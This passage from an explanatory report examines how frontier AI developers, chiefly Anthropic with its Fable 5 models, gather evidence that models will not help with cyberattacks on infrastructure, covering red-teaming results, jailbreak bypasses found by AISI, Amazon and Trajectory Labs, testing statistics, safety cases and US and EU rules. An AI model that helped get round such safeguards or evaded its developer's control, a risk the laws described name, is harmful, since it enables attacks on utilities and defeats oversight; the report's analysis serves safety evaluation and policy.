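Red-teamers who break a model's safeguards prove that it can be done, but those who fail show only that they couldn't do it with the tools and time they had. The public bounty's 1,000 hours are few compared with the time people could spend trying after release. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If it had 200 million users and one in a million spent five hours trying to break the safeguards, their combined time would equal the bounty's. Attackers can also keep trying in later months and share what they learn.

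The comparison partly favours the developer, because professional testers are probably better at breaking safeguards than most criminals and don't have to worry about losing their accounts. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", useful for slowing attackers but unlikely to stop the most determined. Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly is similar. Slowing attackers is worthwhile if most of them resemble those in the August advisory, who looked for poorly protected controllers, since they may give up or use another tool.

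Slowing attackers down helps only if somebody notices them in time. The robustness tests measured how hard the filters were to break, but Anthropic didn't report how quickly its staff spotted a successful break. The June events give a rough idea of how long a repair can take. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the suspension, but some of that time was spent on talks with the government, and the repair alone may have been much faster. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to monitor key reporting channels day and night. A developer could measure how quickly it detects attacks by letting red-teamers attack without warning the monitoring staff, and then publish the results.

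The new filter's figure of more than 99% applies only to the method that Amazon reported. Even for that method, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through in those rare cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A larger gap in the evidence is that the figure doesn't measure how well the filter works against methods nobody has reported, and a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

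Clean results also go out of date quickly. Within a month of launch, Anthropic replaced part of the system that AISI had tested. The replacement was presumably stronger against Amazon's method, but it would take another test to find out whether it was stronger against AISI's. A developer that quotes a red-teaming result should therefore give the date and the version of the safeguards along with the hours of testing.

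### Are safeguards getting harder to break?

Anthropic's safeguards became harder to break between the spring of 2026 and June. The company's automated attacker completed 73% of its tasks against Opus 4.7 with that model's normal safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The tasks were fairly simple, and some of the improvement came from blocking more requests of every kind, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

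The evidence from June to September suggests that resistance to attempts to break the safeguards levelled off. Anthropic revised its automated test, reran it on several models and found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as Fable 5. The tasks changed, so the new scores can't be compared with the 5% reported in June. Similar resistance with fewer harmless requests blocked is still progress, although part of the reduction in blocked requests came about because Anthropic decided to permit more kinds of work.

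Outside testers had little success breaking Fable 5.1's safeguards. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan got useful information from 2 of 200 harmful or ambiguous questions. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

In four sessions, however, Trajectory Labs produced a working attack by also using a second, less capable model. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that Fable 5.1 had supplied only material Anthropic's policy permits, while the second model had done the critical work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results without Fable 5.1. Running the same tasks with the weaker model alone would test this. If the weaker model failed, Fable 5.1 would have given real help while staying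 within the policy, and a test that counted only jailbreaks would have missed that help.

Meanwhile, the underlying model had improved. Mythos 5.1 produced working Firefox attacks in 98% of attempts, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. Even if the safeguards were equally strong, an attacker who broke them in September would therefore get a somewhat more capable model than in June.

Anthropic also changed how it summed up the results. In June it stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak was one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to weaponise, on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's ability. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might fall below that level, so the newer statement rules out less.

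The September evidence also includes no attack by AISI, the outside team that had made the most progress in June. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and the system card reports no AISI attack on Fable 5.1's safeguards. The clean results therefore don't show whether AISI's specialists would have fully broken the safeguards with the few more days they lacked in June.

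## How much evidence would a finding of safety need?

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), under which the developer of a very large model would first have considered whether it could make a positive safety determination. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, the developer could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. These capabilities included enabling at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The damage also had to be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model, so the bill was concerned with uplift.

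### What the first drafts demanded

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave developers two ways to find a model safe. Before training, a developer could do so if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already judged safe and would be no more capable in general. Otherwise, it could train the model under strict precautions and then test it. It had to specify in advance which tests and results would be good enough, and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

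The tests had to allow for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model, which under the draft included further training, new tools and the removal of safeguards. To make the determination, a developer therefore had to show that its model would add little to an attacker's ability to attack a waterworks, for example, even if the model never refused to help.

The $500 million threshold is hard to test for. If a successful attack on a small utility causes $5 million in damage (the invented figure used earlier), an attacker would need to succeed at 100 utilities to reach it. The draft added related incidents together, so a model that could exploit one flaw in a widely used controller might qualify. But the total depends on how many utilities run that controller and how quickly their staff respond, which no test of the model measures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported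 the bill, told the Senate committee that the threshold would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing and recommended dropping it. That was good advice, because it is much easier for a developer to test whether a model helps someone attack a control system than to estimate the damage in dollars.

Under the draft, a developer that couldn't make the determination could still have trained and released its model. It would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and add safeguards before release. It would have had to hold the model back only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

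Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers faced a "catch-22", because they had to judge a model before training it but couldn't do so without training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill only required developers to determine *whether* they could make the finding, which answered the charge that the bill banned training. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to make the finding before training.

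### From excluding a possibility to taking care

The wording changed twice before the legislature passed the bill.

| Version | Standard | What the developer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Evidence that the model lacked the ability, with a margin, even after experts had modified it |
| Early June 2024 | "Reasonable assurance" that the model lacked one | Good grounds for the same conclusion, short of practical certainty |
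| August 2024, as passed | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Evidence that it had tested, protected and documented the model as a careful developer would |

The California Legislature's June draft made a fairly small change by specifying that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The phrase "reasonably exclude" arguably implied this already. By 5 June, the date of the draft, the legislature had also renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

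Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) recommended a more important change, abolishing the exemption. The committee found it confusing to ask developers about a model that didn't exist yet, and thought a bill based on the inherent risk of very large models shouldn't fully exempt some of them. The committee kept "reasonable assurance" for the safety protocol, but the developer now had to give it about the risk of harm instead of the absence of a capability. A model that could attack a waterworks might therefore be acceptable if its safeguards were strong enough.

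The California Legislature's final text replaced the requirement of assurance with one of reasonable care. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A developer could meet this standard and still be wrong about its model. However, the final text also prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, with no explicit exception for a careful developer that had misjudged the risk.

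Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that reasonable care was probably a less rigorous standard than reasonable assurance but gave developers more legal certainty, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years. Reasonable care is also easier to satisfy with documents. The bill's April draft, which used reasonable assurance, would have required a developer to find out whether its model could do harm. Under the August text, which used reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's work with that of its competitors, who might all be testing too little.

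### Proving a negative

Opponents argued that no developer could meet the earlier standards. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Ng wanted regulators to examine particular applications. He also said in TIME that no technology provider can guarantee that nobody will misuse its product.

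The comparison with a motor maker is fair in one respect, which is that an AI developer can't fully control how people use its product either. Ng pointed out that users could jailbreak hosted models and retrain open ones to remove their safeguards, and the April draft required developers to allow for both. But the bill didn't cover every harmful use. A bomb maker can buy a motor anywhere, so one manufacturer's motor doesn't make the bomb significantly easier to build. A model that writes a working attack for someone who couldn't otherwise obtain one contributes much more. The analogy therefore fits ordinary programming help better than the rare abilities the bill was aimed at.

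The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the stronger claim, quoted in Lovely's *Lies and deception*, that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. That was false, as Lovely points out, because the version of the bill then before the legislature required reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty. Brookings similarly corrected researchers at Caltech who had called the task "virtually impossible". The researchers were right about a guarantee covering every possible use, but the bill didn't require one.

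Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) disputed the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to anticipate misuse. He explained that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest but mistaken prediction about a model wouldn't count. He also noted that the large developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models, and that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer. Bengio (2024), a pioneer of deep learning, called the bill a bare minimum against foreseeable risks and noted that it relied on developers' own assessments.

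*Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz's reply to Wiener, contained a better objection. The firm argued that company officers would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody could measure precisely, and that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety. It predicted that the officers' lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. The firm had a stake in the outcome because it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, but its prediction was plausible. A water utility could not act on a statement that a model "may assist attacks on water, power, transport and other systems", even though the statement would protect the company that signed it.

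Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions. He did not base the veto on safety being impossible to prove. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

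Newsom's point about size has held up fairly well, since a good harness can make a weaker model much more dangerous. His point about high-risk environments doesn't fit misuse. A rule based on where a system operates would cover an AI tool that a waterworks installs to control its pumps, but miss a general chatbot that someone in another country uses to attack them. California's later law, SB 53, relies on published safety frameworks instead of a determination of safety.

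### What a run of failures shows

None of the bill's three standards included a number of tests. Statistics can supply one, at least for simple cases.

Suppose testers give a model *n* independent attempts at a task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that clean record is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

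*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate could be above the bound, but a clean record would then happen less than one time in twenty. The table also gives the cost of the attempts at $85 each, roughly what AISI paid for a long attempt on a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Cost at $85 per attempt |
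|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 100 | 3% | $8,500 |
| 300 | 1% | $25,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $255,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million | $255 million |

Ten failed attempts are very weak evidence of safety. A model that fails all ten could still succeed about once in four tries, which is often enough for an attacker who can try again unnoticed. Even a 1% success rate may be too high. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and spends no more than testers would on the same number of attempts.

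The success rate a developer can accept depends on how many attempts it expects after release. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and the developer wants to expect no more than one success in a thousand years, the rate can be no higher than one in a million. No developer will pay for the three million attempts at a cyber range needed to test for a rate that low. It could accept a higher rate if most successes would do little damage, or if utilities would stop most of the attacks that the model got right.

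Capability tests need fewer attempts than these numbers suggest. A model that has the skill for a task usually succeeds far more often than once in a million attempts, so a few hundred failures at a well-designed task are good evidence that the model can't do it with the tools it was given. The earlier grouping left 50 combinations of harm, attacker and request. Testing each one 300 times would take 15,000 attempts and cost about $1.3 million, which a large developer can afford. It is harder to establish whether the testers' attempts resemble the attackers'.

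### When attackers choose their attempts

The formula assumes that test attempts are a random sample of the attempts people will make after release, but attackers look for whatever works and then reuse it.

If ten of 1,000 ways of asking a model for help with an attack work every time and the rest never do, testers who pick 300 at random, allowing repeats, have about a 5% chance of missing all ten. If they do miss them, they will correctly calculate an upper bound of about 1% on the average success rate across all 1,000. That average stops being relevant once an attacker finds one of the ten, because the attacker and everyone who learns of it can then get the model's help every time.

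If the 30 publicly known jailbreaks that failed against Claude Fable 5 counted as independent trials, they would give an upper bound of about 10% on the success rate of publicly known jailbreaks. That bound would not apply to new methods, such as the jailbreak that AISI's specialists built.

Testers can reduce this problem by searching the way attackers do, changing their approach after each failure. But then the attempts are not independent, so the formula no longer applies. A developer can report that skilled people searched for 100 hours and found nothing, but to turn that into a probability, it would have to know how much harder or longer others will search.

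Aviation engineers faced a simpler version of this problem. Two papers from 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered flight software that should fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Running many copies at once would shorten the testing time, but not enough to make it practical.

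Littlewood and Strigini also showed that confidence in a program's reliability grows slowly. Someone with no strong prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect roughly an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Past success supports a prediction over a similar period, but not over one a million times longer.

Manufacturers often try to do better by adding a backup program written by a separate team. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the two should hardly ever fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that two teams may make the same mistake on the same difficult input, so nobody can establish that the failures are independent without running the tests that are too long to run. The objection also applies to AI developers that rely on several layers of filters, because one unusually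 worded request might get past them all.

Testing alone couldn't establish extreme reliability for flight software, even though engineers only had to account for unexpected conditions caused by weather and pilots, not for people searching for an input that would crash it. Testing alone certainly can't establish that reliability for a model that people are trying to misuse.

### A structured argument

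Safety engineers usually address this question with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. A safety case combines tests with other reasons for confidence and exposes its assumptions to criticism. But the argument can still be weak. For example, the evaluation group METR judged in October 2026 that Anthropic's risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment, which is a different danger from misuse.

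Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is simply not able to do serious harm through cyberattacks. Applied to a waterworks, their "cyber inability" argument would run as follows:

1. **Main claim.** The model's cyber abilities don't pose an unacceptable risk in the planned use.
2. **Risk models.** The developer describes the ways in which harm could come about, such as a person of modest skill using the model to break into a utility and stop its pumps. It argues that the list covers everything important.
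3. **Proxy tasks.** For each risk model, it chooses tasks that it can test safely, such as getting from an office network into a simulated control network. It argues that anyone able to cause the harm would also have to be able to do these tasks.
4. **Test settings.** It argues that the model had good enough tools, enough computing and enough skilled help to show what it could do.
5. **Results.** The model fails the tasks, so the developer concludes that it couldn't cause the harm.

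The argument depends on every step. If a developer were 90% confident in each of steps 2 to 5, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only about 66% confident that all four held. This calculation is rough, because the conclusion could still be true if one step were wrong, but it shows that several reasonable assumptions can together make a weak argument.

The proxy tasks should be easier than the real attack, so that failing them rules the attack out. A planted flaw in a small program meets this condition, because a model that can't find it is unlikely to find a real one in a large program. The Cooling Tower range may not, because in a real attack a person could do the office hacking for the model.

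Recent gains in capability have undermined the final step. When Goemans and colleagues published the template, the best models failed most hard cyber tasks, so a developer could report poor results. By the end of 2026 the strongest models were completing simulated attacks on office and industrial networks, as described earlier, so their developers can no longer say that the model fails. They could test with harder tasks, but a model that fails to attack a well-defended bank might still be able to attack a small waterworks.

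The template remains useful for weaker models, which make up most releases. Better harnesses and larger computing budgets raise doubts about the test settings, which a developer can answer by testing more thoroughly. But once a model passes the tasks, more testing only confirms that the inability argument has failed, and the developer needs a different reason to believe that release is safe.

### Safeguards and low uplift

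One alternative is to accept that the model is capable and argue that its safeguards will keep attackers from using it. The developer would have to show that the safeguards block dangerous requests, that breaking them takes a long time, and that staff would notice a break and could repair it before anyone did serious damage. Red-teaming provides evidence for the first two points, but evidence for the others has to come from drills and the company's record with real incidents.

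An argument that safeguards will prevent misuse goes out of date more easily than an argument that the model lacks the skill to cause harm. A model that lacks a skill lacks it for every user, at least until someone retrains it or gives it better tools, but safeguards can fail the day somebody posts a new jailbreak. The safeguards argument also depends on the developer keeping control of the model.

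A developer could instead argue that its model adds little to what attackers already have. It could support this by comparing the model with free models and existing hacking tools, or by running an uplift trial. The argument can still hold if the model succeeds on a cyber range, because attackers may be able to get the same dangerous skill elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument when it showed that weaker models could reproduce the results of Amazon's bypass.

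The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that comparing each new model with earlier AI models can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. Suppose each release makes attacks 10% more likely to succeed than the last. Every developer could call its own contribution small, but after ten releases attacks would succeed about 2.6 times as often. Also comparing each model with what attackers could do before they had AI would show the total increase.

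The April draft of SB 1047 partly avoided this problem by letting a developer rely on a comparison only if its new model was no more capable than one already judged safe. A chain of such comparisons couldn't end with a model more capable than the first, but any mistake in the first judgement would carry over to the later ones.

Developers also rarely specify how much uplift is too much. Jackson and colleagues found that company policies depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few policies have used numbers. One threshold in Magic's policy is a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a limit of doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Without a number, two people can agree on the result of an uplift trial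 but disagree about whether it supports release.

A developer can use both arguments together. If the safeguards argument had a 10% chance of being wrong and the low-uplift argument a 20% chance, both would be wrong only 2% of the time if the errors were independent. But as with Butler and Finelli's backup programs, the errors may not be independent. A developer that underestimates its model may underrate its uplift and also give it weak safeguards, so the chance that both arguments are wrong could be higher than 2%.

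### Combining weak evidence

A developer may have a clean range test, an expert's opinion, a few incident reports and a partly successful jailbreak, none of which settles whether the model is safe. Jackson and colleagues propose combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as the model's skill or the number of attackers. Each node has several possible states, and their probabilities add up to 1. Arrows show which nodes influence each other. When new evidence changes the probabilities at one node, the software recalculates the rest.

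In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance its model would substantially help someone attack a small utility. The model then fails a range test. Because the harness is poor, the developer believes even a dangerous model would fail this test 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a harmless one. Experts also explore the model freely and find nothing, which would happen 70% of the time with a dangerous model and 95% with a harmless one.

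The starting odds of danger are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each result multiplies them by the chance of seeing it with a dangerous model divided by the chance of seeing it with a harmless one:

0.25 × (0.60 / 0.95) × (0.70 / 0.95) ≈ 0.116

Odds of 0.116 correspond to a probability of about 10%. The two clean results have halved the developer's estimate, which is useful but far from a finding of safety.

The calculation treats the two results as independent evidence. If the experts used the same poor harness, they would probably also miss a dangerous model that had failed the range test. If the chance of that is 90% instead of 70%, the estimate falls only to about 13%. A network can represent this with a node for harness quality that has arrows to both tests, so that the developer doesn't count two results with the same weakness as independent reassurance.

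The developer can then add the harm itself to the network. Suppose that a serious attack on a utility has a 4% chance of happening each year if the model is dangerous and 1% if it isn't. If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, as originally estimated, the overall chance of an attack is 1.6%. After the two clean results, it is 1.3%. If an expert then says that the 4% should be 10%, the overall chance rises to 1.9%, which is higher than it was before the tests. Jackson and colleagues recommend varying the inputs in this way, known as sensitivity analysis, to find out which matter most. Here the developer would learn that it needs better information about attackers more than it needs another range test.

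The input numbers come from past incidents, academic research, tests of the model and expert opinion. Where data are scarce, the method can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, if an expert estimates a 10% success rate and that estimate is given the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 2 successes in 20 trials. If 30 real trials then produce no successes, the combined estimate is 2 in 50, or 4%. If the expert's estimate were given the weight of 200 observations, the same trials would lower it only to about 9%. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the expert, and that decision can matter as much as the trials.

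Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-assisted attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. They also acknowledge that practical networks often reduce an attack to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes, and that somebody has to keep revising the network as attackers and models change. Other fields with few accidents to learn from, such as shipping and the chemical industry, have used the method, but the paper's worked example is phishing, for which there are far more records than for attacks on water plants.

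They suggest testing a network by checking whether it would have predicted real events, such as a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations. Developers could now run the same test on the 2026 intrusions at water utilities. A few correct predictions about common attacks would still provide little evidence about a rare catastrophe.

The method's main benefit may be that people have to state their disagreements as numbers. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may discover that one means 1% and the other 15%. Readers may mistake a figure such as 1.3% for a measurement, so a developer should publish the different reasonable inputs it tried and the range of answers they produced.

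### The cost of each mistake

Even an accurate probability doesn't determine whether to release the model. Jackson and colleagues say that deciding what level of risk is intolerable is a matter for society, not statistics. That decision depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

If the developer releases a dangerous model, attackers may do damage that they couldn't have done otherwise. If it withholds a harmless one, customers lose a useful product, and utilities lose help in finding their own weaknesses. Let *L* be the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the benefit lost by withholding a harmless one. Releasing has the lower expected cost if the probability of danger is below:

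*B* / (*B* + *L*)

With *L* at $500 million and *B* at $50 million, the limit is about 9%, so the developer in the example, who estimates 10% or 13%, should not release the model yet. If *B* were $100 million, the limit would be about 17% and the same evidence would justify release. Requiring near-certainty makes sense when the possible loss is enormous compared with the benefit, but requiring it for every model would keep many worthwhile products off the market.

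The formula doesn't account for the fact that a developer can release a withheld model a month later but can't undo the harm of a town going a week without water. It also leaves out that withholding achieves less if a competitor is about to release something similar. The developer can also test further before deciding. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, spending $25,500 on another 300 attempts is clearly worthwhile if the result could change the decision.

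The two losses also fall on different people. The developer earns the revenue from a release, while the residents of a town with a damaged waterworks bear much of the harm, though they had no say in the decision. A company that estimates *L* from what it might have to pay in court will choose a lower figure than those residents would. Outsiders can challenge that figure only if the company publishes it.

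## What do the rules now in force require before release?

Outsiders can challenge a developer's risk estimate only if they can see it. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish some of their reasoning. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy much of SB 53. The European Union's rules are more demanding, while the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements.

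### The catastrophes that California's law covers

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do at least one of the following:

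- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law's phrase "foreseeable and material" with an early version of New York's bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack would fail the New York test but could still count as foreseeable. SB 53 doesn't define "material", which presumably excludes risks too small to affect a decision.

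The limit on cyberattacks matters most for infrastructure. An intruder might ask a model for a script, run it against a waterworks, report the error and ask for a better one. Because a person directs every step, that attack seems to fall outside the definition, however many people it hurts. If the intruder instead gave an AI agent the same target and left it to work overnight, the attack could fall within the definition. The attackers in the August advisory used AI to write scripts, which looks more like the first case.

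A July draft of the law covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final law still covers assistance with weapons but not with cyberattacks.

The July draft also counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final law counts only a single incident. At the invented figure of $5 million per utility, an attacker would have to damage more than 200 utilities in one incident to pass $1 billion. A simultaneous attack through one shared flaw might count as a single incident, but a campaign that moved from town to town for a month probably wouldn't. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court might have to decide.

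Under one exception, a developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another broadly trained AI model. Developers therefore can't excuse each new model by pointing to the previous one, a practice that Jackson and colleagues feared could make an intolerable risk seem normal.

### What a developer must publish in California

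SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 has a similar limit. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. The developer chooses the thresholds. For each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety.

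The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a water utility might first read about a model's hacking ability on the same day that attackers get access to it.

The law doesn't require a particular level of confidence. If a developer estimated a 10% chance that its model would substantially help someone attack a utility, as in the earlier example, it could publish that estimate and release the model, provided its own framework allowed this. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses an honest mistake if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This resembles SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, except that it applies to the developer's public statements instead of its decision to release.

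SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes their promises enforceable. If a framework rules out releasing any model that can complete an attack on a simulated plant until its safeguards pass a particular test, releasing one without that test breaks the law. The developer can weaken the promise later, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The requirement gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it also encourages them to promise little, because a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to violate than a commitment to 300 test attempts without a safeguard failure.

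### New York removed its ban

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended Act that she signed on 27 March 2026 removed this ban and a requirement for annual outside audits. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

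New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) drops the ban. It repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the limit on cyberattacks. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not release a model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, not the model's safety.

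New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. Developers must report a critical safety incident to this office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. In both states, the definition of such an incident depends largely on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report that someone had used its model to cut off one town's water.

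### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois uses the same definition of catastrophic risk but adds independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties under that part of the Act. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving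 the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor could catch a developer that promised to test its model against a simulated waterworks and never did. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether the model is safe, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

The audit is also annual, but developers release models more often than that. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and followed it with Fable 5.1 by September. An auditor who arrived the following spring would examine decisions about models that customers might no longer use. The audit could still improve the next release decision, but it would come too late to prevent a bad release.

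### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, covers actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The risk must be specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. "Systemic" has a wider meaning in the Act than in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and includes deliberate misuse. Unlike the American state laws, the definition has no exception for attacks that a person directs.

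The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four main duties for providers of these models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to fulfil these duties. In its chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that a company must complete before release if it has signed the Code:

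1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists the risks its model could create and writes scenarios for the systemic ones. It has to consider past incidents and similar models.
2. **Analyse them.** It tests the model using state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for abilities nobody expected. It then works out how harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity, in words or numbers.
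3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the model with criteria set in advance, usually measurable levels of capability. It must leave a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements in the model and the possibility that someone gets round the safeguards.
4. **Proceed or hold back.** It may release the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, or add protections and repeat the assessment.

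Before release, the developer must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for its decision. The justification must include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which it would no longer hold, such as a large improvement in the tools attackers connect to the model. The developer must also supply test results and methods, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

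These requirements address several weaknesses of testing. The Code's principles call for developers to consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available to run it. A developer that tested with a poor harness and a small token budget would therefore have trouble defending its results. The Code also requires developers to define at least one capability level that the model hasn't reached. A developer whose model had passed the highest defined level, as OpenAI's Astra did, would need to add a higher one.

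### How the Code treats attacks on infrastructure

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, includes the appendices on identifying risks. These appendices give "risks to critical sectors or infrastructure" as an example to consider and list offensive cyber capabilities as a possible source of systemic risk. METR's (2025) template, drawn from the Code, lists cyber offence as one of four key risks and describes it as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".

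A developer could reasonably argue that help with guessing weak passwords at one small waterworks is neither large-scale nor sophisticated. That argument would be much less convincing if thousands of utilities used the same exposed controller because, under the Code, developers should also consider whether a risk could cascade or whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm.

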